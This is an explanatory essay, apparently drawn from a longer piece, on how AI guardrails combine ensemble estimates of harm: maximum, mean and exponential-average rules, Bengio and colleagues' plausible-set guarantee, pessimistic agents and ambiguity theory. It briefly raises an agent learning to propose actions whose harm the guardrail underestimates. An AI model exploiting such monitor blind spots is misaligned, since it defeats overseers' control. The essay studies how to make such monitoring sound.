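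Averaging the highest few estimates avoids this defect. For the folder, the average of the highest two is (0.40 + 0.03)/2 = 0.215. Unlike the second highest estimate, this average depends on how high the top estimate is. If the fifth member's estimate were 0.99, the average would rise to 0.51. The average of the k highest estimates never falls when a member's estimate rises, and it is never below the mean. It is an upper bound on the true probability if at least k members do not underestimate it. A single estimate above k × C is enough to block the action. Finance uses a similar measure, expected shortfall, for the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

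As with quantiles, it matters whether k stays fixed as the ensemble grows. The worst 2 of 5 and the worst 40 of 100 are both the top 40%, but averaging them divides a lone estimate of harm by 2 in the first case and by 40 in the second.

### One exponential average

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty all come from a single formula. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Their pessimistic formula for rewards r_i is −b log mean exp(−r_i/b), where the logarithm is natural and b is a positive number that sets the degree of caution. For harm, where high values are bad, the minus signs disappear:

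E = b × log( (exp(h_1/b) + … + exp(h_M/b)) / M )

The signs are easy to get wrong. The version without minus signs, when applied to rewards, is the paper's optimistic rule, which raises a score when ensemble members disagree.

For the folder with b = 0.1, the five exponentials are 1.11, 1.22, 1.22, 1.35 and 54.60. Their mean is 11.90, which has a logarithm of 2.476, and multiplying that by 0.1 gives an exponential average of about 0.248. By coincidence, this almost equals the mean of the estimates plus one standard deviation.

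Hahami and colleagues derive the formula by imagining an adversary who reweights the members. In terms of harm, the adversary maximises the weighted average minus a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The penalty is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best choice gives each member a weight proportional to exp(h_i/b). For the folder, that puts about 92% of the weight on the fifth member. The weighted average is then 0.369, the penalty is 0.121, and the difference is 0.248.

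The same adversary helps explain the other rules. If there is no penalty for changing the weights, the adversary puts all the weight on the highest estimate, which gives the maximum. If the penalty for any change is infinite, the weights stay equal, which gives the mean. If there is no penalty but no member can have more than half the weight, the result is the average of the two highest estimates. The second largest estimate does not fit this pattern, because the adversary can always leave the weights equal and so never produces a result below the mean, whereas the second largest estimate for the folder is below the mean.

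**Large b.** When b is large, exp(h/b) is approximately 1 + h/b + h²/(2b²). Averaging this over the members, taking the logarithm and multiplying by b gives:

E ≈ m + s²/(2b)

As b grows, the second term vanishes, leaving only the mean. For moderately large b, the formula is approximately the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b). At b = 1, both the full formula and this approximation give 0.108 for the folder.

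**Small b.** Let H be the highest estimate. Taking exp(H/b) outside the average gives:

E = H + b × log( mean of exp((h_i − H)/b) )

The highest member contributes 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, and no member contributes more, so the mean is between 1/M and 1. E is therefore between H − b log M and H. As b shrinks towards zero, E approaches the maximum, H. At b = 0.01, E is already 0.384 for the folder.

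These limits also show that adding members that give 0 lowers a lone estimate by at most b log M under the exponential average, whereas the mean divides it by M. In the earlier case of a lone 0.9 among 100 members, the mean was 0.009, while the exponential average at b = 0.1 is 0.44.

For ensembles of the usual size, Hahami and colleagues recommend the short formula, m + s²/(2b) in terms of harm, as a default. It is exact when the estimates are normally distributed, and small ensembles contain too little information to estimate the further terms. (With five members, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%.) This advice suits harm estimates less well, because a single high value skews them. At b = 0.1, the short formula gives 0.212 for the folder, below the full formula's 0.248. When b is below about 0.038, its result exceeds the maximum estimate, and at b = 0.01 it gives 1.25,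 which is not a probability. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure with ten reward models, two of which give a suspect response a low score. For small b, the short formula gives a reward below all ten scores, which no weighted average of them could produce. The full formula always stays within the range of the estimates and never falls when one of them rises, so it seems the better default for a guardrail.

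At small b, the exponential average is almost as sensitive to one faulty member as the maximum is. It also tends to be too low when it is computed from a small sample of theories instead of the whole posterior. In the earlier example, where only one theory predicts harm and its posterior weight is 0.05, the exponential average over the whole posterior at b = 0.1 is 0.70, but most ensembles of five random draws miss that theory and give 0.

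How to choose b for a guardrail is an open problem. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to a coefficient that RLHF already uses to keep the trained model close to its starting point, though they say the two need not match. A guardrail that only checks actions has no such coefficient. b must also suit the size of the probabilities. If all the folder's estimates were 100 times smaller, b = 0.1 would give 0.00097, barely above the mean of 0.00096. To get the same degree of caution, b would have to be 100 times smaller too. A sensible starting point is to tie b to C and then check how high a lone estimate must be to block an action.

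The table does this for C = 0.10 and b = 0.1, assuming that every other member gives 0.

| Aggregation rule | Result for the folder | Lone estimate needed to block, 5 members | 20 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.40 | above 0.10 | above 0.10 | above 0.10 |
| Average of the worst two | 0.215 | above 0.20 | above 0.20 | above 0.20 |
| Exponential average | 0.248 | above 0.23 | above 0.36 | above 0.52 |
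| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.248 | above 0.17 | above 0.37 | above 0.91 |
| Mean | 0.096 | above 0.50 | impossible | impossible |
| Second largest | 0.03 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

### Worst cases in a sequence of actions

A rule that is reasonable for one action can give strange results when a guardrail applies it to every step of an agent's plan. Suppose an agent plans to delete five old folders, and each of the ensemble's five members suspects a different one. Each member gives a harm probability of 0.08 for the folder it suspects and 0 for the other four. The maximum at each step is 0.08, so the maxima add up to 0.40 expected harms for the plan. Each member's own total is 0.08, because every maximum comes from a different member.

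In general, the sum of the maxima is at least as large as the largest of the members' totals, and the two are equal only if one member has the highest estimate at every step. The difference matters for any guardrail that limits a plan's total risk, such as one with the risk budget that Bengio and colleagues left to future work. With a budget of 0.10, a guardrail that adds up the maxima stops the agent at the second folder, while one that keeps a separate running total for each member allows all five deletions. A guardrail that only compares each step with C = 0.10 also allows all five, but it would still allow them if every member estimated 0.08 at every step, which would bring each member's total to 0.40.

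The gap widens as plans get longer. Suppose five members have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.001, independent across members and steps. Over 100 steps, the sum of the maxima is about 0.116 above the average total. The largest of the members' totals is only about 0.012 above it, because each member's errors partly cancel out.

Separate totals need a stronger assumption, however, so they are not always the right choice. They give an upper bound only if at least one member does not underestimate the risk of the whole plan, whereas adding up the maxima requires only that, for each step, at least one member does not underestimate that step's risk. If the five members learned from different records and each is right about its own folder, the plan's expected harms are 0.40, and separate totals of 0.08 would be far too low.

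Researchers have studied this problem in robust Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is a standard model of sequential decisions, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability. In the robust version, the probabilities are uncertain, and the aim is to do well under the worst model in a given set. Grand-Clément explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that the set is rectangular if an adversary can choose the worst behaviour in each state independently. Any combination of parts from different models is then also in the set. Five separate theories do not form such a set, but taking the maximum at each of five steps in effect adds every combination of them, giving 3,125 composite theories, most of which nobody proposed.

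Rectangular sets are popular because they make the computation much easier: standard methods can find the worst case one state at a time. For other sets, Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. A guardrail with five members and a fixed plan avoids this difficulty because it only has to compute five totals. Choosing the best plan is harder, because even with two candidate models, the best policy may have to depend on everything that has happened so far.

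Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, let the adversary change the model in only a limited number of states, arguing that everything rarely goes wrong at once. In the folder example, suppose the normal estimate at each step is the mean, 0.016, and only one step can take its worst value. The total is then 0.08 + 4 × 0.016 = 0.144, which lies between a single member's total of 0.08 and the summed maxima of 0.40.

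They also show how to set the limit when deviations are independent. If each of 100 states has a 2% chance of deviating, their bound implies that no more than six will deviate, with a probability of at least 95%. This result relies heavily on independence, which a mistake that affects many steps in the same way would violate. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) also criticises rectangular sets, but proves that finding the best deterministic policy under such a limit is probably even harder than the usual NP-hard problems. Mannor and colleagues give an efficient method for a version in which the decision maker sees each deviation after it happens. The method works backwards from the last step, keeping count of how many deviations remain.

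Offline reinforcement learning has a more direct way to avoid mixing theories. In *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) consider all the predictions of future reward that fit the data and are consistent from one step to the next. They then take the lowest predicted total once, at the starting state, instead of lowering the estimate at every step. The equivalent for a guardrail is to add up each member's risk estimates over the whole plan, then take the maximum across members.

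Penalising every step can even raise a reward estimate that the penalty was meant to lower. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares two ways of using the mean minus one standard deviation to estimate future reward. In one, every member learns from the same penalised estimate of the next step. In the other, each member learns from its own unpenalised estimates, and the penalty is applied only at the end. With a shared estimate, the penalties from different steps are multiplied by weights that can be negative, so a penalty at one step can become a bonus at another. In 221 of the paper's 1,000 simulations of a simple decision problem, the shared-estimate method produced a bonus. This cannot happen when the members stay separate, because the method then subtracts a single standard deviation, which is never negative.

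## Guardrails that trust the most cautious plausible theory

A maximum is only useful if it covers the right theories. A maximum over every conceivable theory would block every action, since at least one theory predicts harm from any given action, but a maximum over too few might leave out the correct one. Bengio and colleagues (2024) use posterior weights to decide which theories to include. Unlike the theories held by their committee of wise people, real theories do not all fit the evidence equally well, so most of the paper, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, is about how little posterior weight a theory can have before a guardrail can safely ignore it.

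In the paper's mathematics, a theory assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and to the event that a proposed action causes harm. One theory on the list is true, meaning that it generates the data. Nobody knows which one, but its prior weight is above zero.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a different folder, and four theories about that folder have survived the evidence so far:

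| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm estimate | Weight × harm | Weight as a share of the total down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused: nobody needs the folder | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| Copied: another server has the files | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.294 |
| Audit: an auditor may ask for the files | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.105 |
| Billing: a program reads the files every night | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.050 |

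The weighted mean is the sum of the fourth column, 0.086, so a guardrail that uses the posterior predictive allows the deletion at C = 0.10.

### The result for independent data

The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, such as repeated rolls of the same die. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its harm estimate, picks the theory with the largest product, and compares that theory's harm estimate with C. In the folder example, the billing theory has the largest product, so the guardrail compares its harm estimate of 0.90, not the product of 0.045, with C and blocks the deletion.

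Proposition 3.3 states that, after enough observations, the chosen theory's harm estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof takes a few lines. With independent data, the true theory's weight tends towards 1, so from some point on it has the highest weight. Write w* and h* for the true theory's weight and harm estimate, and w and h for those of the chosen theory. Then:

w* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w* × h*

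The left inequality holds because no theory has more weight than the true one, and the right because no theory has a larger product than the chosen one. Dividing by w* gives h ≥ h*.

The weakness is the condition "after enough observations", because nobody can tell when there have been enough. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, which is tiny if they differ only about something rare. Suppose harm follows 1 in 1,000 actions of some kind, and a rival theory puts it at 1 in 10,000. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 2,100 recorded actions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true theory.

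The rule can fail before that point. If the billing theory were true but had a weight of 0.01, its product would be 0.009. The audit theory would then have the largest product, so the guardrail would use 0.30 even though the true probability was 0.90.

### The result for changing data

Independence is unrealistic for an agent, because its earlier actions, such as deletions, affect what it observes later. Without independence, the true theory's weight may never approach 1. The stronger result requires only that this weight be unlikely to fall very far.

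To prove this, Bengio and colleagues track a number W, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight, so W rises when the evidence is misleading. Suppose the true theory gives tonight's backup an 80% chance of success, its only rival gives 40%, and each has a weight of 0.5, so W starts at 2. If the backup succeeds, the true theory's weight rises to 2/3 and W falls to 1.5. If the backup fails, the weight falls to 1/4 and W rises to 4. The average of these two values of W, weighted by the true chances, is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, the same as the starting value.

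This holds in general. An observation raises W only if the true theory gives it a lower probability than the theories do on average. Observations occur with the probabilities the true theory gives them, so those that raise W happen less often than the theories predict on average. As a result, W stays level or falls on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the stock had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, an investor could buy it now, sell it at that price and make money on average. The chance must therefore be at most 1 in 20.

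Proposition 4.2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If the prior weight is 0.25 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior weight never falls below 0.0125. The remaining chance of failure, at most 5%, covers the guardrail's whole lifetime rather than a single check, which is valuable for a guardrail that checks a million actions a day.

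Proposition 4.3 divides the largest product of weight and harm estimate by this floor, which is δ times the true theory's prior weight. For the folder, that gives 0.045/0.0125 = 3.6. Since it exceeds 1, it is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

### The plausible set

In Proposition 4.5, the floor determines which theories the guardrail uses. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. It then compares the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps, called the plausible set, with C. The last column of the table shows each theory's share of that combined weight. At α = 0.1, the audit theory narrowly passes with 0.105, but the billing theory fails with 0.05, so the highest estimate in the set is 0.30.

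The guarantee requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the floor then keeps the true theory's weight above α at all times. The combined weight is never more than 1, so every theory with a weight of at least α passes, and the true theory stays in the plausible set. The maximum over the set is therefore at least the true probability of harm for every action the guardrail checks.

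If the true theory had a prior weight of 0.25, a 95% guarantee would require α below 0.0125. An α that small admits all four theories and raises the result to 0.90. The next table shows the results for other values of α.

| α | Theories in the plausible set | Result | Guarantee if the true theory's prior weight is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.294 | Unused | 0.01 | none |
| 0.106 to 0.294 | Unused, copied | 0.02 | 58% at best |
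| 0.051 to 0.105 | Unused, copied, audit | 0.30 | 80% at best |
| 0.05 or less | All four | 0.90 | about 80% or more |

Lowering α from 0.051 to 0.049 triples the estimate. The estimates in the top two rows are also below the weighted mean of 0.086. A maximum over plausible theories can therefore be less cautious than an average over all theories, because the average still gives a little weight to the theories that the maximum excludes.

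The plausible set is always finite. If the top theory has a weight of 0.60, the set contains at most 5 theories at α = 0.1 and at most 41 at α = 0.0125. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding these theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. Random sampling is inefficient, since it takes 239 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing a theory with a weight of 0.0125 at least once.

The set also helps with a problem that averaging handles badly. Suppose that under one theory, harm occurs when somebody loses records, and under a rival theory, it occurs when the server's log shows such a loss. As long as the log works, the two theories predict the same data, so evidence can't separate them. The agent then proposes to switch off the log, which is certainly harmful under the first theory and harmless under the rival. If the priors favour the rival by 99 to 1, the average harm estimate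 is 0.01, but the maximum over the plausible set is 1 if α is at most 0.01. The guardrail has to stop the first attempt, because once the log is wrong, its entries count as evidence against the correct theory.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem small enough that they could calculate the posterior exactly. A bandit is a set of slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts, and theirs has ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all of them start with equal weight.

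The bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a limit. This limit is roughly the expected mean reward of the best arm, so the arms with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. This imitates situations in which profit conflicts with safety. The agent prefers arms that it expects to give higher rewards. It can make up to 25 pulls, but the episode also ends early if the guardrail forbids every arm.

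Over 10,000 episodes, Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails: the rule for independent data, the maximum over the plausible set, the posterior predictive, and a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory. The results depended heavily on α:

- With α close to 0, the plausible-set rule blocked almost everything. There were few explosions and little reward, even when C was fairly high.
- With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent.
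- With α in between, it performed much like the posterior predictive. Sometimes it had less reward and more explosions, and sometimes the reverse.

The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the plausible-set rule with a low α, although the experiment violated the former's assumptions. With the posterior predictive, the bandit never exploded when C was low. At C = 0.10, even the cheating guardrail often let the bandit explode, since 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of at least one explosion. No rule can fix that, because the threshold is too high for 25 pulls.

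This is weak support for the cautious rule, which had no consistent advantage over averaging in the middle range, where the agent could still get things done. Part of the reason may be that the guarantee doesn't apply there. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, and any α above 0.001 provides no guarantee. At the start of an episode, when all the theories are tied, α = 0.1 admits only ten of the 1,024. The tie-breaking rule determines which ten, and they probably don't include the true theory.

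In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random for 10,000 episodes, with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of α, the maximum over the plausible set was at least the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem requires, but this was due to the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually produced an underestimate.

### The pessimistic agent of 2020

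The approach grew out of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an idealised agent that is cautious about its own actions instead of checking another agent's. The agent ranks its world models (theories that predict the next observation and reward) by posterior weight, and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. If the four folder theories were world models, β = 0.90 would include unused, copied and audit, and β = 0.96 would include all four.

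Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, and it needs no definition of harm. For any such event, one can construct a copy of the true world model that is identical until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The copy fits all past data as well as the true model does, so the data can't lower its weight relative to the true model's. If β is high enough to include the copy, the worst-case reward for causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

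If the copy has a prior weight of q, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time by its own choice is at most (1 − β)/q. With q = 0.001, a 95% guarantee needs β = 0.99995. The copy is on the agent's list only if the event is simple enough to compute. The theorem applies to good and bad events alike, so the same caution also discourages the agent from making an unprecedented improvement.

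An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. They don't say how long either takes, and the agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of models.

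In a post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and was unsure how useful an agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. The same difficulty arose four years later in the exploding bandit, which had no mentor to take over when the guardrail blocked every arm.

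Work on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy a demonstrator, came between the two. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about that work, proposes that the program ask for help when plausible models disagree. Bengio and colleagues' plausible-set theorem is a variant of a result by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) from the same line of research.

The plausible set can be much smaller than the 2020 agent's set. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.5 and 5,000 others have 0.0001 each. With β = 0.99, the agent has to consult about 4,900 theories. With α = 0.01, the guardrail consults only one. Both methods always include any theory with a weight of at least 0.01, which is all the guarantee requires.

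### Is the true theory on the list?

This approach depends on the true theory having a prior weight above zero, an assumption usually called realizability. The assumption fails when the real world isn't among an agent's hypotheses, which MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) lists as one of the basic problems for an agent that has to model the world it is part of.

An example from the guardrail paper's appendix, recast here in terms of harm, shows how the guardrail can fail badly when none of its theories is correct. An action causes harm with probability 0.5, but the only two theories put the probability at 0.1 and 0.9. They start with equal weight, and as outcomes come in, their weights swing back and forth forever. Whenever there have been two more harmless outcomes than harmful ones, the 0.9 theory has a weight of 1/82, or about 0.0122. Even at α = 0.0125, the plausible set then contains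 only the 0.1 theory, so the guardrail's upper limit is 0.1, a fifth of the true probability.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned 2026 draft that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against AI-written text, states the objection most bluntly. It argues that to verify that the list contains the true theory, a designer must verify that the system's model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible. On this argument, a designer who could do that would already have solved most of the safety problem the guarantee was meant to address.

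The draft is not an authoritative source, and its claim that the guarantee has no fallback is too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. This is only a partial fallback because it would limit the harm probability under the closest theory, and a theory can be closest overall while badly underestimating one rare hazard.

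A designer doesn't have to identify the true theory, only to make the list broad enough to contain it. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class that covers essentially every world a computer program could simulate, which they consider large enough that assuming it contains the true theory is harmless. But a broader class leaves less prior weight for individual theories. If every extra bit of description halves a theory's prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior weight of about 8 × 10^−31, and a 95% guarantee needs an α 20 times smaller than that. An α that small could let an enormous number of theories into the set, and some of them would probably predict harm from whatever the agent proposed.

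Data can recover some of this weight. Cohen and Hutter point out that, after a period in which the mentor chooses the actions, the posterior can serve as a new prior. If that period raised the true theory's weight to 0.25, the designer could return to an α just below 0.0125. But the designer would need to know the true theory's weight without knowing which theory is true. The assumption is easy to satisfy on paper, but the objection seems right in practice because it's hard to check whether the true theory has enough weight for a usable α.

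The group's later work leaves this problem open, since the 2026 Scientist AI design measures safety only relative to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues (2026) also assume that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep a deployment's total risk acceptable, and state that designers must check or assume this for each kind of harm. Infra-Bayesianism is a research programme that tries to avoid assuming realizability. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a theory for cases where the environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses.

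### Countable theories and exact posteriors

The proofs also require the list of theories to be countable, meaning the theories could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Neural networks with real-valued parameters are uncountable, so a prior spread smoothly over them gives each network a weight of zero. Computers store parameters with limited precision, which makes the list finite, but a network with a billion 16-bit parameters still has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. An even prior over them would be useless for choosing α.

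The need for an exact posterior is a more immediate obstacle. When one of the co-authors introduced Bengio and colleagues' paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, they expected readers to object that obtaining such a posterior was the hard part, and they agreed. They described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Bengio is more hopeful in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, because more computing power brings estimates closer to the true posterior, so a guardrail of this kind could become safer as AI becomes more powerful. This is an advantage, but more computing power does not correct a bad list of theories.

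Bengio and colleagues list many of the same open problems. They don't know how to limit overcaution, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help. They also propose training neural networks to do most of the computation in advance, so that estimating the posterior and searching for a cautious theory are fast enough.

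A complete theory of the world is also too large to handle, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong. Such bounds are the most direct answer to the realizability objection because they could remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. The remaining problems are how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability, and how to allow for errors in the learned estimates. These errors may not be random, because an agent might learn to propose actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates.

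### Why a neural ensemble does not inherit the guarantee

If we treat five trained networks as five theories with a weight of one fifth each, and α is at most 0.2, the plausible set contains all five and the rule becomes the ordinary maximum. The theorem's guarantee requires one of the five to be the true theory, but any trained network is almost certainly wrong about something. The true theory therefore has a prior weight of zero, and no positive α is small enough to give a guarantee.

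Equal weights are not a posterior. The supermartingale argument starts from a prior that doesn't depend on the data and tracks the true theory's weight through successive Bayesian updates. An ensemble's designer produces the members from the data, gives them equal weights and usually doesn't update those weights. Suppose one member gives a harm estimate of 0.90 for a common kind of action, the other four give 0.01, and the action turns out to be harmless 1,000 times. The maximum is still 0.90. With Bayesian updates, two harmless outcomes would have cut that member's weight from 0.20 to about 0.0025, low enough to drop it from the plausible set at α = 0.009. The equal-weight ensemble therefore loses the protection against misses and also keeps blocking actions that the evidence indicates are harmless.

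A designer could freeze the networks in the ensemble and use all later data to update only the weight given to each. The theorem would then apply from that point, with prior weights of one fifth, but only if one of the frozen networks gave exactly the right probabilities for everything that followed.

The networks' errors determine how often an ordinary ensemble's maximum is still a valid upper limit, so designers have to measure those errors. The random-pull test in the exploding bandit suggests measuring how often the limit holds for dangerous actions separately, because a maximum that is high enough for nearly all actions may still be too low for most dangerous ones.

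## Arguments from decision theory for and against the worst case

A designer who takes the maximum of an ordinary ensemble has no proved guarantee and needs another reason for doing so. Decision theorists offer one for situations they call ambiguous, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. In one of their main theories of ambiguity, every option is judged by its worst case.

The debate goes back to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 60 are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $10 for drawing a black ball than for drawing a red one. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather bet on red or yellow than on black or yellow. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring black to red implies that the probability of red is below 1/3. Since yellow adds the same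 probability to both bets, preferring red or yellow implies that the probability of red is above 1/3.

Expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, rules this pattern out. Under that theory, a person gives each event a single probability and picks the option with the highest average value, so a prize that both bets share can't affect the choice between them. People who choose as Ellsberg described seem to want known odds. Exactly 30 balls win in the bet on black, and exactly 60 win in the bet on red or yellow.

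### The maximum as maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler's (1989) theory, maxmin expected utility, permits Ellsberg's choices. The decision maker has a set of priors instead of one, works out each option's expected utility under every prior, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. For the urn, the priors range from no red balls to 60. The worst-case expected winnings are then $3.33 for black and $0 for red, so the decision maker bets on black. In the second pair of bets, they are $3.33 for black or yellow and $6.67 for red or yellow, so the decision maker bets on red or yellow. Both are the usual choices.

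They proved that a person's choices follow this rule exactly when those choices satisfy five axioms. Three are also part of expected utility: the person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good as another however the world turns out ranks at least as high. The other two distinguish the theory from expected utility.

Expected utility theory requires that if f is better than g, then a lottery between f and any third option is better than the same lottery between g and that option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of certainty-independence requires this only if the third option has the same value in every state of the world.

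**Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. For example, bets on red and on yellow each have a worst case of $0. If a coin toss decides between them, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the mix of balls, so the worst case rises to $3.33. Full independence would rule out any gain from this hedge.

To apply the theory to a guardrail, we can treat each ensemble member as a prior. With the benefit B and loss L used earlier to set C, allowing the action is worth B − L × h_i on average under member i, and blocking it is worth nothing. The lowest value across the members is B − L × max(h_1, …, h_M), which is negative exactly when the maximum exceeds B/L. This is the maximum rule with the cost-based threshold C. (Gilboa and Schmeidler's set also includes every weighted average of its priors, but no average can exceed the highest estimate.)

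*Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a choice as objectively rational if every prior in the set supports it, and as subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's. For the folder of old records at C = 0.10, four members' estimates support deletion and one supports keeping the folder, so neither choice is objectively rational. The maximum blocks the deletion, because it allows an action only if the benefit justifies the risk on every member's estimate.

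### Between the worst case and the mean

The simplest compromise, the Hurwicz rule, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, which for harm is θ × (highest estimate) + (1 − θ) × (lowest estimate), where θ is the weight on the worst case. The folder's estimates run from 0.01 to 0.40, so θ = 0.5 gives 0.205, and the guardrail blocks at C = 0.10 whenever θ is above about 0.23. Estimates between the two extremes don't affect the result, so it would still be 0.205 if three of the folder's low estimates rose to 0.40.

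Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all the estimates. They give each prior a weight w_i, calculate the option's expected utility u_i under that prior, and rank options by

sum over priors of w_i × φ(u_i)

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ bends downwards, a bad result under one prior counts for more than an equally large good result under another.

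The exponential average is a special case. With equal weights, u_i = −h_i and φ(x) = −exp(−x/b), the sum is minus the average of exp(h_i/b). The exponential average is b times the logarithm of that average, so it ranks actions in the same order as the sum.

The smooth model represents beliefs in the weights and the attitude to ambiguity in φ. This suits a guardrail because evidence can change the weights without requiring the designer to choose a new level of caution. If the folder's fifth member had half the weight of each of the others, the exponential average at b = 0.1 would fall from 0.248 to 0.197, while the maximum would stay at 0.40.

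Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes that the model achieves this separation. That is a serious problem for economists, who have to infer both beliefs and attitudes from people's choices. It matters less for a guardrail, whose designer sets the weights and φ directly.

### A test with two actions

Suppose all five members give action A a harm probability of 0.10. Four members give action B 0.01, and the fifth gives it 0.20.

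| Aggregation rule | A | B | Safer action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.048 | B |
| Second largest | 0.10 | 0.01 | B |
| Exponential average, b = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.086 | B |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.124 | A |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |

At C = 0.15, a guardrail that uses the maximum allows A and blocks B. If the two actions are different ways of doing the same job, blocking B makes the agent choose A, and the mean harm estimate more than doubles.

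Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, use a similar test to argue against worst-case estimates. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000, which makes its overall risk 1 in 20,000. They argue that anyone should choose B, even a risk-averse person. Risk aversion can justify paying extra to avoid a large loss, but here both chemicals have the same possible outcomes, cancer or no cancer, so only the probability matters.

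For a single action and sound weights, this argument seems right. There are two main ways to resist it.

An ensemble's equal weights are not a posterior, so a designer might reasonably distrust them. B's mean of 0.048 gives the fifth member a probability of 1/5 of being right. If that probability should be above about 0.47, B is the more dangerous action, so only a large error in the weights would reverse the ranking in this case.

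The second way concerns repeated actions. If an agent takes action A 1,000 times, it causes about 100 harms. If it takes B 1,000 times and the same member is right throughout, there is an 80% chance of about 10 harms and a 20% chance of about 200. A company that could survive 100 harms but not 200 might choose A, although B causes only 48 on average. Nichols and Zeckhauser make a similar comparison between two pesticides, one that causes about 10 extra cancers a year and one that has a 5% chance of causing 100. They doubt that many deaths at once are worse than the same number separately, and argue that even if they are, this is no reason to inflate the estimate of the risk. A designer can instead give large total losses more weight when choosing the threshold.

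If the harm is recoverable, B is better than its mean estimate indicates, because the agent can learn from a harm and change its choice. After one harm from B, Bayesian updating raises B's mean estimate to 0.17, and the agent can switch to A.

### Arbitrary sets, reversed plans and refused information

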